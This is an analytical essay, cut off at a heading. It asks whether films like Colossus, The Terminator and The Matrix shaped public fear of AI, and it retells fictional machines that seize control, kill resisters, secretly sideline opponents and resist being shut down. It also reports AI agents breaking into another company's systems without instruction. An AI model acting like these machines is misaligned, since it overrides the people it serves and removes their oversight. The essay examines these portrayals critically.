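# Machines that judge humanity in film and fiction, and their influence on public views of AI risk

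## The claim that films shaped fears of AI, and what would count as evidence

Science fiction often depicts intelligent machines that judge humanity inadequate and then rule or destroy it. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a supercomputer in charge of a nuclear arsenal sets up a dictatorship. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer system starts a nuclear war, and in *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep people inside a simulated world. Many commentators believe that such films have shaped public fears of artificial intelligence (AI).

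On 20 September 2026, three journalists discussed killer machines in cinema on NPR's film segment *Cineplexity*. People inside AI companies had spent the previous week warning about their own technology. The host, Elissa Nadworny, opened with a clip from *The Terminator*, in which a soldier explains that the machine "decided our fate in a microsecond", and one from *The Matrix*, in which the program Agent Smith calls humans a disease. Her colleague Scott Detrow said he had been thinking about *The Terminator* for about two years. He took its lesson to be that an AI with too much power will seize control and kill people. Geoff Brumfiel, a science correspondent, preferred *Ex Machina* (2014) and *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the makers of a machine mean well but get something they did not intend. He was less sure what to make of the AI workers' warnings, and did not know that the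 world was headed for "The Terminator" scenario "just yet".

The broadcast is good evidence that journalists use films to make sense of AI news, but weak evidence that the films made anybody afraid, because the speakers had other reasons for alarm. Ten days earlier Detrow had interviewed Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned in protest from the AI company Anthropic. In that interview, NPR's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), Coxon justified his warning by saying that AI systems were gaining abilities very quickly and that nobody yet knew how to control them safely. He also told listeners to look at science fiction and wonder whether it was really so crazy. He told CBS News, in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), that the development of AI "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'".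 Anyone who listened to him that week heard an argument, news and a film reference together.

In the technical debate, superintelligence means a machine that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described something close to it in CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning* when he said he expected AI to become "smarter than most or all humans in most or all ways". Misalignment means that a system pursues aims other than those its makers or users intended. Coxon's example was a group of agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) at the company OpenAI, which broke into another company's systems without being instructed to, because doing so might help with their task.

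A system of modest ability can be misaligned, and a superintelligence might do exactly what its makers wanted. A misaligned system also need not hate humanity or pass judgment on it. The films usually give the same character great intelligence and hostile aims, so viewers have little occasion to separate the two.

### Three claims in one

The statement that films made people afraid of AI contains three claims: the films show machines in a certain way, people expect something similar from real AI, and they expect it because of the films. Each claim needs its own evidence, and good evidence for the first two is not evidence that the films caused the belief.

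People differ in how they describe what these films portray. NPR's opening clips were of machines that condemn humanity. Кравцев, in *От симуляции к ядерному ультиматуму* ("From simulation to nuclear ultimatum"), a list of AI films from a Ukrainian news site, sees a different motif in *Colossus*, *WarGames*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. In his reading, trusting machines with too much power or specifying a task badly is enough to make them dangerous, even if they feel no hatred. Anyone who claims that public fears match the films has to say which reading they match.

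The claim about belief has a similar difficulty, because "fear of AI" might mean that a person thinks AI is dangerous in general, expects armed robots, or thinks the danger is near. A film could change the kind of danger a person pictures without changing how much they worry, or the reverse. Researchers cannot distinguish these effects with a single question about whether someone is worried about AI.

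The claim is hard to support mainly because it is causal. A film caused a belief if, without the film, the person would have believed something else or believed it less firmly. Writers often go from noting a resemblance to claiming a cause. Landymore's *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI* reports that in January 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained on a podcast about respected people who had painted an "end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative". He added that many people had grown up with science fiction and enjoyed it, but that it was not helpful. Taken literally, his remarks mean that the warnings sound like science fiction and do harm. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Nvidia CEO, Jensen Huang* turned them into the causal claim that the fears are "far too influenced by the science fiction tales from the 20th century".

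The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) makes a more scholarly version of the claim. It reports on four workshops that brought together more than 150 experts, and states that both fictional and non-fictional narratives have real-world effects and that the *Terminator* films have been shaping public perception of AI since 1984. The experts ranged from literary scholars to AI researchers, and their judgement deserves some weight, but the report gives no measurement of viewers with its statement about the *Terminator* films. The films' director, James Cameron, has suggested the opposite. WTOP News' *AI might be watching you* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen."

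### How a story could change a belief

A causal claim is easier to test if it comes with a mechanism. Researchers who study media and judgement have described three mechanisms that could apply here.

The slowest is cultivation, the theory that long exposure to media makes people's picture of the world resemble what the media portray. The American communication researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues developed it for television, which they call "a centralized system of storytelling". On this theory, a single programme matters little compared with the pattern that drama repeats year after year. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research* accordingly defines the method by heavy exposure to television's most stable and repetitive content.

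Gerbner's test compared heavy television viewers, who according to *A First Look at Communication Theory* watched four hours or more a day, with light viewers, who watched less than two. Researchers ask otherwise comparable people in both groups a question whose answer in television drama differs from the true one. The difference between the percentages of heavy and light viewers who give the television answer is the "cultivation differential". For AI, a television answer might be that any sufficiently clever machine will turn on its makers. The theory suits the subject in one respect, because media should have most influence where people have little experience of their own, and nobody has experience of a superintelligence.

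Cultivation theory fits badly in another respect. McGraw Hill's *Cultivation Analysis* points out that the theory assumes people watch whatever is on. Science fiction fans choose what they watch, so their existing attitudes may lead them to the films. The theory also assumes that content is fairly uniform, but films about AI include friendly machines as well as murderous ones.

Narrative transportation works within a single story. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) defined it as absorption into a story, combining mental imagery, emotion and focused attention, and proposed it as one way narratives affect beliefs. Someone absorbed in a plot has little attention left for arguing with it. Green and Appel (2024) list reduced resistance to persuasion among the processes that may follow, and note that the likelihood of absorption depends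 on the person, the text and the situation. Detrow described what sounds like an instance when he told NPR that the nuclear blast over Los Angeles in *Terminator 2* (1991) had always "freaked me out". But being frightened by a scene does not necessarily change what a viewer believes about the world. Viewers know that Skynet, the computer system in those films, does not exist, so if they take any belief from the story, it will be a general idea consistent with it, such as that an advanced machine will attack if people try to switch it off.

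In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Examples of machines taking over come to mind very easily. Qubit's Hungarian essay *Az AI-katasztrófáról kész történeteink vannak, de a pozitív jövőt nehezen tudjuk elképzelni* ("We have ready-made stories about AI catastrophe, but struggle to imagine a good future", 2026) observes that a small allusion is enough to evoke the world of *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. This may work even on people who have never seen *The Terminator* and know its imagery only from posters and jokes.

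But people can recall an example easily and still think it unlikely. If a warning first reminds a listener of a film, the listener may treat the warning as fiction too. Coxon evidently expected this reaction, since he conceded to NPR that his scenario "all sounds very much like science fiction" before he argued for it. Huang's complaint also relies on this reaction, because calling a warning a science fiction narrative invites people to discount it. Familiarity with films could therefore raise fear in one listener and lower it in another, and a study that reports only the average would miss both effects.

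These mechanisms should produce different patterns. If cultivation is at work, differences between viewers should build over years and track their total viewing. If transportation is at work, a single film should change the views of absorbed viewers more than those of bored ones. An availability effect should be strongest just after a reminder, such as a news item illustrated with a robot skull, and then weaken.

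### Films as a mirror of existing fears

Public fears of AI may have come first and shaped the films, which would also explain why the two resemble each other. Film-makers live in the same society as their audience, and a studio that wants to frighten people will use what already frightens them.

Cold War nuclear command is the best example. A missile launched from one superpower could reach the other in about half an hour, which left little time for human deliberation and gave both governments a reason to rely on computers for warning. People could worry about a fault in such a system without having seen a film about one. The films then put that worry on screen. *Colossus* begins with a government handing its nuclear arsenal to a machine to keep the peace. In *WarGames* (1983), as WTOP News recounts, a teenager hacks into a North American air defence computer that cannot tell a game from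 a real war.

*Terminator 2* explicitly links AI to nuclear weapons. SlashFilm's *James Cameron Wrote The Greatest Anti-AI Scene In Movie History* recalls the scene in which the heroine, Sarah Connor, confronts the engineer whose work will lead to Skynet and tells him that men like him built the hydrogen bomb. Some of the deepest fears on the NPR programme were also nuclear. The scene Detrow found most frightening was a nuclear explosion, and Brumfiel compared the race between AI companies to the making of the bomb, which people continued because they feared someone else would build it first.

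The Royal Society's account of nuclear power supports the mirror view, because the real events came before the dystopian visions. Images of the mushroom clouds over Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the invisible danger of radiation contributed to those visions. According to the account, the visions then influenced how policy debates treated the risks of nuclear energy, and some workshop participants thought the fears had helped build a concern for safety into the industry. A story can therefore reflect a fear and then strengthen it or pass it on. A viewer born after the Cold War has no memory of its alarms and may know automated nuclear war mainly through Skynet.

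The view that films mirror public fears also has limits. The Cold War can explain the missiles in these plots but hardly the machines' rebellion, which is older. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", ends with the robots destroying their masters. The Royal Society also gives reasons for dark plots that have little to do with public mood: conflict holds an audience, a world in which nothing goes wrong makes a dull story, and studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes. If so, the number of killer machines on screen in a given year is a poor measure of how many people feared machines that year.

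News coverage and expert warnings could also explain public fear of AI. In September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon's resignation "lit a match to a growing pile of concerning developments", and long-standing worries spread within days from AI laboratories to living rooms and governments. This happened without the prompt of a new film. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Huang by then blamed the leaders of AI companies for scaring the public. Thomas Dekeyser, who has written a history of resistance to machines, suggested a motive in NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026). He said that talk of existential risk makes AI look immensely powerful, which helps companies that need investment. Films may still have contributed by making the warnings easier to picture, but anyone who attributed the public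 fear measured that month to films would first have had to account for many other influences.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Gerbner's research programme already treated the questions separately. It had one line of work on how institutions select and produce media content, a second that counted recurring images in that content, and a third, cultivation analysis, that looked at the audience. Research on AI stories uses a similar range of methods. At the Royal Society's workshops, for instance, participants heard an analysis of a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles, a way to look for recurring motifs in far more films than one critic could watch.

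| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Close reading of a film or novel | What the machine does, the reasons it gives, and how the story invites the audience to judge it | What viewers noticed, remembered or believed |
| Counts across many films | How common a portrayal is, and whether it has become more common | Whether audiences accepted it |
| Surveys | What people expect of AI, and whether keen viewers answer differently from others | Whether viewing produced the difference |
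| Experiments | Whether a particular story changes people's answers, since chance decides who sees it | What decades of viewing do, or whether a change lasts, unless researchers return later |
| Case histories | That a named person used a film to explain or justify a decision | How often this happens, or what the person would have done without the film |

Experiments handle self-selection better than other methods do, but they are poorly suited to studying cultivation. *A First Look at Communication Theory* notes that cultivation takes months and years, while most experiments measure change over 30 or 60 minutes. An experiment may therefore be too short to find an effect, or may find only a brief change in mood.

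Surveys that compare people who have seen films like *The Terminator* with people who haven't may understate the films' influence, because non-viewers have grown up among viewers and may have absorbed the plots from them. *Cultivation Theory and Media Effects* says of the television research that "the cards are stacked against finding evidence", and argues that even small differences may therefore point to large consequences. This reasoning is fair up to a point, but relying on it is risky because if a small difference counts as a sign of a large influence, it is hard to say what result would count against the theory.

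The details of what people believe would be better evidence. If people expect a machine to become conscious at a definite moment, or to despise humanity, and these ideas are common in films but rare in expert warnings, then films are a more plausible source than the news. Even then, people and screenwriters might independently attribute human motives to machines. The case that films cause these beliefs would be much stronger if people randomly assigned to watch such a film became more likely to hold them, and if the effect lasted for some weeks.

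## What happens in Colossus, the novel and the film

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* is an American thriller about a defence computer that takes over the world to prevent war. Joseph Sargent directed it for Universal Pictures. James Bridges adapted the script from *Colossus* (1966), a novel by the British author D. F. Jones, who later wrote two sequels. The computer explains itself at length, so viewers can compare its stated reasons with what it does. The human characters also get several chances to stop it.

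### From switching on to World Control

Dr Charles Forbin, played by Eric Braeden, has designed Colossus, a supercomputer to run the nuclear defences of the United States and its allies. The government expects a machine without emotions to make better decisions than hot-headed and fallible people. In the opening scene Forbin switches Colossus on and leaves it deep inside the Rocky Mountains, with its own nuclear reactor and a radiation barrier that keeps everyone out.

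At this point Colossus's only purpose is to prevent war. It can launch the American missiles but cannot aim them, according to *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, an article on Sci-fi Interfaces, a website that reviews the design of fictional technology. More than 100,000 remote sensors and communication devices feed it the world's radio, television and satellite traffic.

People had their best chance to keep control before this scene, when they could have built in an off-switch or required a person to approve each launch. The AI researcher David Pynadath, in *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), traces the missing switch to the machine's funding. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, comes from a space programme, and an astronaut can shut down its higher functions. Colossus comes from a military programme whose designers feared Soviet saboteurs, so they locked everybody out, including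 themselves. Sci-fi Interfaces describes most of the plot as believable, but not the missing off-switch.

Soon after the President presents Colossus to the world, it displays a warning: "There is another system." The Soviet Union has a similar machine, called Guardian. The CIA director admits that his agency had seen signs of a large Soviet project but did not know what it was. Colossus asks for a link to Guardian. Its motive is still unclear, since a defence computer has good reason to examine the enemy's system. In the novel, Forbin agrees to the link because it seems to fit the machine's mission. The President agrees because he hopes to learn what Guardian can do. Neither machine had yet threatened anyone, and both governments could have refused. But Colossus already controlled the missiles, so a refusal might only have led it to make its first threat sooner.

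The two machines begin with multiplication tables and reach calculus in less than an hour. Within a few hours their printouts contain a new statement about gravitation, and Forbin tells the President that science seems to be advancing by centuries in seconds. The machines then switch to a language that nobody can follow, so their makers can no longer tell what they know. Sci-fi Interfaces objects that the film hardly shows this intelligence and leaves the audience to take Forbin's word for it. The objection matters because Colossus later demands obedience on the grounds that its judgement is superior.

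Both governments fear that the machines are trading military secrets, and they agree to cut the line. Colossus and Guardian demand it back. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at an oil field in western Siberia, and Guardian fires one at an air force base in Texas. The governments then give in, and Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but its own missile destroys the oil field and a nearby town. Sci-fi Interfaces points out that the Russians say they were trying to reconnect Guardian and ran out of time, so people die even though their government has already decided to obey.

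The two governments then lie to the public about it. The Americans announce that a test missile went off course, and the Soviets blame a meteorite, so almost nobody learns there is anything to resist.

Forbin next flies to Rome to meet Dr Kuprin, the designer of Guardian. They plan to talk outdoors, where Colossus, which cannot move, would struggle to overhear them. But Colossus finds out about the meeting, and the machines threaten Moscow with a missile unless Soviet agents kill Kuprin. The film blog Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek (2024) describes a policeman shooting Kuprin before Forbin can speak to him. Colossus explains that Kuprin was redundant because of Forbin's presence, and was an unnecessary security risk.

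Colossus now wants Forbin alive and under constant watch, so it has people install cameras and microphones around him. Forbin tells it that his colleague Cleo Markham is his mistress and that he needs privacy with her. When he asks for every night, Colossus reminds him that it asked what he requires, not what he wants, and they settle on four nights a week. Colossus switches off the bedroom camera as agreed, and the scientists use those hours to pass messages without its knowledge.

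Their slow plan is to replace the missiles' triggers with dummies over three years, during ordinary maintenance. Forbin reasons that nobody can reach the computer itself and that its only real power over people is the missiles. Their quick plan is to overload Colossus with a doctored test program. Colossus detects the overload immediately and orders guards to shoot the men responsible, two technicians according to the synopsis in TCM's *The Forbin Project*. It also orders that their bodies be left in Forbin's view for 24 hours.

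Colossus does not seem to notice the dummy triggers. It has by now acquired a voice, and announces that it and Guardian have become one. *Colossus: The Forbin Project (1970)*, a scholarly essay on a University of Southern California website, describes the American machine destroying the Soviet one, but most accounts describe a merger. The combined machine orders both governments to aim their missiles at the countries it does not yet control. Forbin's side celebrates because retargeting the missiles gives technicians an excuse to open them and disarm them much sooner.

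Colossus then addresses the world as World Control and offers peace if people obey. It detonates two missiles in their silos, one in each country, where crews were fitting the dummy triggers. It had known about the plot and let the conspirators believe they were succeeding. People now have no secret way to disarm it. They could still openly refuse to work for it, because it needs soldiers to shoot for it, technicians to aim its missiles and builders for the larger computer complex it plans on Crete, whose 500,000 inhabitants must leave. But Colossus could destroy a city in response to each refusal, and the film ends before anyone refuses.

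In the closing exchange, Colossus tells Forbin that humanity will reach new heights under its absolute rule and dismisses freedom as an illusion. It predicts that he will in time regard it "not only with awe and respect, but with love", and Forbin answers, "Never!"

### Whether Colossus despises humanity

SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes the machine as "emotionless, arrogant and practically omnipotent". Colossus is certainly arrogant in the sense that it habitually ranks its own judgement above everyone else's. That sense fits better with "emotionless" than arrogance as a feeling does. Contempt would also require Colossus to regard people as worthless and act against them for that reason.

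Some lines in the world broadcast sound contemptuous. In TCM's transcript, Colossus calls man "his own worst enemy" and tells people that all they will lose is "the emotion of pride". But it also says it will restrain humanity and promises to solve famine, overpopulation and disease, which would be pointless if it hated people and wanted them gone. A reviewer in the science fiction magazine Strange Horizons also treats its control over people as a means to peace, because humans are the greatest source of war and a machine that must guarantee peace has to control them.

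The killings partly support this reading. Colossus destroys the oil field to restore the link, has the technicians shot to deter sabotage, and blows up the silos to show that it knew of the plot. Each act protects the machine's control or makes people obey. Leaving the bodies under Forbin's window is cruel, but Colossus does it to frighten him and his colleagues.

Kuprin had been plotting against the machines, so Colossus could have justified his death just by calling him an enemy, but it also calls him redundant. By that reasoning, a person's life counts only while the machine has a use for it, and anyone whose skills someone else shares is in danger. This is indifference to individuals rather than hatred of them.

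Colossus claims it had to kill thousands of people to establish control and so prevent millions of later deaths. Sci-fi Interfaces takes this argument seriously. By its figures, war has killed between 150 million and 1 billion people in human history, so a machine that thinks in numbers would consider sacrificing even a million lives well worthwhile. The article compares Colossus to an adult who rightly snatches a toddler away from a busy road, even though the child cries.

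The comparison to an adult protecting a toddler from traffic assumes that a nuclear war was coming and that milder methods would have failed to prevent it, but nobody in the film has shown either. Forbin and the two governments are also not toddlers, and could have followed an explanation if Colossus had offered one. Sci-fi Interfaces concedes much of this. It blames the machine for making demands and then killing people instead of setting out its forecasts, and it notes that in reality people backed away from nuclear war without a dictator. Counting the lives saved also doesn't justify the deaths in Siberia, which prevented no war that anyone was about to start.

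Colossus bases its prediction that people will love it on a low opinion of them. It expects them to defend it out of self-interest, which it calls the most enduring human trait. That support is plausible, since people who no longer fear war or hunger may well defend the ruler who ended both. But Pynadath considers Colossus too optimistic about love and expects most people to answer as Forbin does. Even so, a machine that despised humanity would have little reason to care how people came to feel about it.

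According to SF Encyclopedia, the film's underlying message is that it is better to be human and idiotic, even at the risk of a third world war, than to surrender autonomy to machines. A publicity line preserved in Fonts In Use's *colossus the forbin project 1970 titles* similarly promised an age in which "peace is compulsory, freedom is forbidden", so the audiences it attracted expected a dictatorship rather than an extermination.

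Sci-fi Interfaces' *Report Card* complains that the film presents Colossus as just another brutal dictator and never acknowledges that the dictator's plan is working: no more soldiers will come home in body bags, and the money for armies can go to better things. The complaint is fair about the human characters, none of whom weighs the end of war against the loss of freedom. But Colossus makes this case itself in a speech to the whole world. In a line quoted in RetroZap's *Colossus*, it says it has done what its makers built it to do and calls war "wasteful and pointless", and nobody refutes it.

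In 1970, *The New York Times* noticed the ambiguity, calling the computer the film's "hero-villain" in the headline of Vincent Canby's review. Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek spotted a boy in the crowd scenes who wears a Colossus Project T-shirt as he listens to the broadcast. He may have put it on before the machine became a dictator, or he may already admire it.

Colossus has contempt for human self-government, but it does not condemn the species. It cares about the total number of human lives but not about individuals. Later retellings can blur this. *Eric Braeden on How Colossus First Predicted the Rise of AI*, Weiss's article for the science fiction channel Syfy, accurately describes Colossus as a machine that deems itself superior to the human race. But a reader who knows only that summary could easily expect a machine that kills people because it looks down on them.

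### The novel and its sequels

Jones's novel, set in the 1990s in a country called the United States of North America, has the same outline but places more of the blame on the President. Forbin tells him he has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, but the President is eager to be rid of the responsibility and dismisses them. The film's Forbin shows no such doubts at the start, so the film is more about his overconfidence in his own work.

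The novel's machines are also harsher. Once the leaders restore the link, Colossus and Guardian destroy both missiles in flight, but the explosions still kill thousands of people. Soviet agents behead Guardian's designer, whom Jones calls Kupri, for "anti-machine activities". When Colossus discovers the tampering with the warheads, it sets one off in its silo and then fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles as punishment. Forbin begs it to kill him. Colossus assures him that he and the rest of humanity will come to respect and even love it, and he answers "Never!", as in the film. But the novel's last word is "Never?", which leaves open the possibility that Colossus is right.

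In Jones's *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), the prediction comes partly true. Five years later, a more advanced Colossus on the Isle of Wight has abolished war and poverty, which suggests that the promises in its broadcast were sincere. A growing religious group, the Sect, worships it. Forbin, now married to Cleo and living on the island, works as its chief human representative and has accepted its rule.

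In the same novel, Colossus has a secret police and punishes opposition with decapitation. It also experiments on prisoners to understand human emotion better. When the Sect arrests Cleo, who belongs to a secret resistance group, Colossus sends her for three months to a centre in Tahiti, where one experiment re-enacts the Roman legend of the abduction of the Sabine women. The film's Colossus kills for control, but in this novel it also makes people suffer in order to learn about them, which suggests that it remains indifferent to individuals even once it is safe.

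An unexpected radio transmission from Mars offers the resistance a way to destroy Colossus. Forbin, horrified by what is happening to his wife, delivers the mathematical problem that disables it. As it breaks down, Colossus tries to warn him of a threat from outer space that it had been preparing to meet. Two objects are already on their way from Mars, and by overthrowing the tyrant Colossus the rebels have removed the planet's best defence.

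*Colossus and the Crab* (1977) goes further in rehabilitating the machine. The Martians want half of the Earth's oxygen, which would kill nearly a quarter of humanity. Forbin and his old colleague Blake decide to revive the original Colossus under the Rocky Mountains. At first it disappoints them by arguing that the plan should go ahead because it serves humanity's long-term interests. It is still willing to sacrifice a great many lives to save more. After regaining the nuclear arsenal, it negotiates a smaller and slower extraction that both sides can accept, and it promises to guide humanity to Mars in the far future, when the Sun will destroy the Earth. Forbin dies in the fighting and Colossus buries him.

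In the 1966 novel, Colossus is a tyrant with a plan that might work. By the 1977 sequel, the plan has ended war and poverty, and people have turned back to the machine for protection. Jones never retracts the executions or the experiments, so the sequels hardly clear Colossus of blame, but they make it very difficult to see it as a machine that hates humanity. The film includes none of the sequels' developments.

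### Reviews, box office and influence

The film cost $2 million, and much of its crew came from Universal's television side, according to the film website I See a Dark Theater. Pynadath reports that the manufacturer Control Data Corporation supplied $4.8 million worth of real computer equipment, more than twice the budget. TCM, however, reports that the computer on screen was the one the studio used for its payroll.

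Critics liked the film. Canby found it "full of surprising moments of humor and intelligence". It received a Hugo nomination for best dramatic presentation in 1971, and in 1980 the magazine *Cinefantastique* ranked it the decade's second-best film, behind *The Exorcist*. It has an approval rating of 88 per cent on Rotten Tomatoes, though from only eight reviews.

Few people went to see the film. Universal opened it in May 1970 as *The Forbin Project*, in a single New York cinema and without publicity, and it took $7,473 in its first week. The studio withdrew it, put the computer's name back in the title and reopened it in Los Angeles in August. A release on 37 New York screens in October brought in about $150,000. The film took $308,828 in total at the cinemas tracked by the trade paper *Variety*. Braeden told Weiss that it "came out at a very bad time", when Hollywood was short of money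 and audiences were staying at home.

The film drew too few people to have moved American opinion directly in 1970, however strongly it affected those who saw it. Even if every ticket had cost only a dollar, ticket sales of $308,828 would mean about 309,000 admissions in a country of more than 200 million people. *Variety* did not track every cinema, but Weiss cites the American Film Institute for a total gross of less than half a million dollars. The film reached later audiences on video from 1988, on DVD from 2004 and on Blu-ray from 2018, but *The Terminator* had already come out in 1984.

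*Colossus* could still have reached the public indirectly, through film-makers who saw it and borrowed from it. Universal and the production company Imagine Entertainment announced a remake in 2007, with Ron Howard as the likely director, and Will Smith joined as the star in 2010. Three writers worked on the script in turn, the last in 2013, and then the project lapsed. Weiss also reports Braeden's recollection that the young Steven Spielberg came to watch the shooting, but neither this nor the planned remake shows that *Colossus* influenced another film.

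The best evidence concerns James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*. Braeden had a part in Cameron's *Titanic* (1997). He told Weiss that after one scene Cameron said "Never!" to him. Braeden took it as criticism until Cameron asked whether he remembered the last word in *Colossus*, and he concluded that Cameron was "a big fan". Gross tells the same story in *Eric Braeden on Hollywood, Soaps and the Computer That Took Over the World*, but he also heard it from Braeden, so both articles rely on Braeden's account.

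The anecdote shows that Cameron knew the film by the time he was shooting *Titanic* in the 1990s, but not that he had seen it before he wrote *The Terminator*, or that he used it. His own account, in BFI's *The Terminator came to me in a dream*, does not mention *Colossus*. It starts in Rome in 1981, when he had a fever and dreamed of a chrome skeleton coming out of a fire. He names the killer robot in *Westworld* (1973) and the murderers of 1970s slasher films among the characters related to his own killer, and he recalls thinking that nuclear war was likely, given enough time.

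That silence is weak evidence against an influence, because the interview is mostly about the robot assassin and the making of the film. *Colossus* has no robot assassin, so if Cameron took anything from it, it would be Skynet, the defence computer in the background, which the characters name only twice in the first film. BBC's *How 1984's The Terminator predicted our AI fears* calls Colossus "a proto-Skynet", and the likeness is close, because in both stories the United States entrusts its defences to a computer that then uses nuclear weapons against people. But two writers who feared nuclear war could have arrived at this plot separately. To establish the influence, Cameron would have to say that he had *Colossus* in mind when he invented Skynet, and he doesn't say so in the BFI interview or in Braeden's story.

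## How other machines in fiction reach their verdict on humanity

Colossus rules people because it thinks they will destroy themselves if nobody stops them. Other fictional machines turn on humanity for different reasons. Jack Williamson's humanoids want to keep everyone safe, Skynet treats people as a danger, and the computer in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" hates them. The computer in *WarGames* nearly starts a nuclear war without having any opinion of humanity.

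In the table, "ground" is the reason the machine or the story gives for the machine's actions, and "remedy" is what the machine does to people.

| Work | Year | Original task | Ground | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "With Folded Hands" (story) | 1947 | Serve, obey and protect people | People come to harm when they run their own lives | Forbid every risk and operate on the brains of those who resist |
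| "The Evitable Conflict" (story) | 1950 | Manage the world economy | Opponents of the Machines endanger humanity | Quietly deprive them of influence |
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (story) | 1967 | Fight a world war | Hatred of the species that made it | Kill everyone except five people and torture those |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* | 1968 | Run a spaceship | The crew plan to disconnect it, which endangers the mission | Kill the crew |
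| *WarGames* | 1983 | Simulate and conduct nuclear war | None: it is trying to win a game | Try to launch the missiles, then stop |
| *The Terminator* | 1984 | Run American defences | All people are a threat | Nuclear war, then extermination |
| *The Matrix* | 1999 | Agent Smith polices a simulated world | The machines need energy; Smith also despises people | Keep people captive in the simulation |
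| *I, Robot* | 2004 | Run a robot manufacturer's systems | People cannot be trusted with their own survival | Impose a curfew and kill those who resist |
| *WALL-E* | 2008 | Steer a ship full of evacuees | None: it follows an old order | Stop them from going home |
| *Avengers: Age of Ultron* | 2015 | Keep the peace | Humanity stands in the way of peace and must change or die | Drop a city on the Earth |
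| *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* | 2021 | Act as a phone assistant | Resentment at how people treat their phones | Shoot everyone into space |
| *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* | 2025 | Sabotage computer systems | Barely explained | Nuclear war |

### Machines that protect people from themselves

Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction. Its main character, Underhill, sells household robots so clumsy that he can stop them only by repeating a command slowly, in the proper pitch and rhythm. Walking home one day, he finds a new shop run entirely by small black machines called humanoids. Their name plates carry the directive "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." One of them greets him by name, offers his wife a free trial and tells him it is time to discuss liquidating his business. It adds that the humanoids have already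 eliminated human unhappiness on many other planets.

In these scenes, people let the humanoids in without any threat of violence, because the machines do the housework well. The humanoids' booklet shows a woman stooping over a stove, then relaxing while a humanoid serves her, and Underhill thinks women will find it irresistible.

The last part of the directive gives the machines grounds to stop almost anything a person does, since almost everything carries some risk of harm. Their duty to protect people therefore overrides their duty to obey them. According to Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, a review of the story and the novel that followed it, the humanoids forbid whatever is "dangerous, exciting, or new". They also count unhappiness as harm, so they treat a person who objects as a patient. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* describes the treatment as brain surgery that removes both the impulse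 to rebel and the memory of having rebelled.

Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids, hoping to end war. He tries and fails to destroy the centre that controls them, and they operate on him. Underhill sees the result and hurriedly assures them that he is perfectly happy. He ends the story with his hands folded, because there is nothing left for him to do. Galaxy Press, a publisher of classic genre fiction, reads that final image to mean that fighting the humanoids is futile.

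Isaac Asimov's robots are governed by similar rules. His First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure "a human being" or to let one come to harm through inaction. In "The Evitable Conflict", the Machines that manage the world economy follow a version that refers to "humanity" instead, a small change with large consequences. COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"*, a summary on a site for teaching literature, quotes this version: "No Machine may harm humanity; or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm."

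The World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, notices that the Machines, which should be faultless, have made small errors, supplying wrong information that has led to people losing their jobs. He finds links to the Society for Humanity, an organisation that opposes the Machines, and suspects its members of tampering. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines are making the errors deliberately, to move members of the Society out of positions where they could do damage. The Machines reason that humanity would suffer without them, so anyone who works against them threatens humanity.

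Nobody dies in this takeover, and hardly anyone notices it. Byerley finds the news horrible, while Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, because wars and slumps will now be avoidable. One drawback, according to an EBSCO reference article on Asimov's robot stories, is that the Machines have also made themselves indispensable. Asimov leaves the reader to decide whether Byerley or Calvin is right.

In the film *I, Robot*, Asimov's laws govern VIKI, the central computer of a company that makes household robots. VIKI reasons much as the Machines do, but uses force. It orders the robots to confine people to their homes and attack those who resist. When the heroes confront it, VIKI points to wars and the poisoning of the Earth and tells them, "You cannot be trusted with your own survival." It compares people to children and says that some humans must die so that humanity can be safe.

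These remedies differ because the rules protect different things. Williamson's directive protects "men", and his humanoids apply it to every person, so they cannot sacrifice one for the good of the rest. They keep everyone alive but take away everyone's freedom. A machine that protects "humanity" can weigh one person's loss against other people's gains, so an individual may lose a job, as in Asimov's story, or a life, as in the film. Colossus makes the same kind of calculation as VIKI.

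None of these machines bears people ill will, although a summary can suggest otherwise. *Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini et al., 2021), a survey of film robots by engineers in Tehran, cites *I, Robot* for an AI that sees humanity's destruction as a first step in the evolution of robots. But VIKI claims to be ensuring that mankind continues to exist, and its curfew would make little sense if it were trying to exterminate people. VIKI may be wrong about what people need, but its mistake is to protect them too much. The robot Sonny, who understands VIKI's logic, rejects the plan as heartless.

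### Machines that see people as a threat

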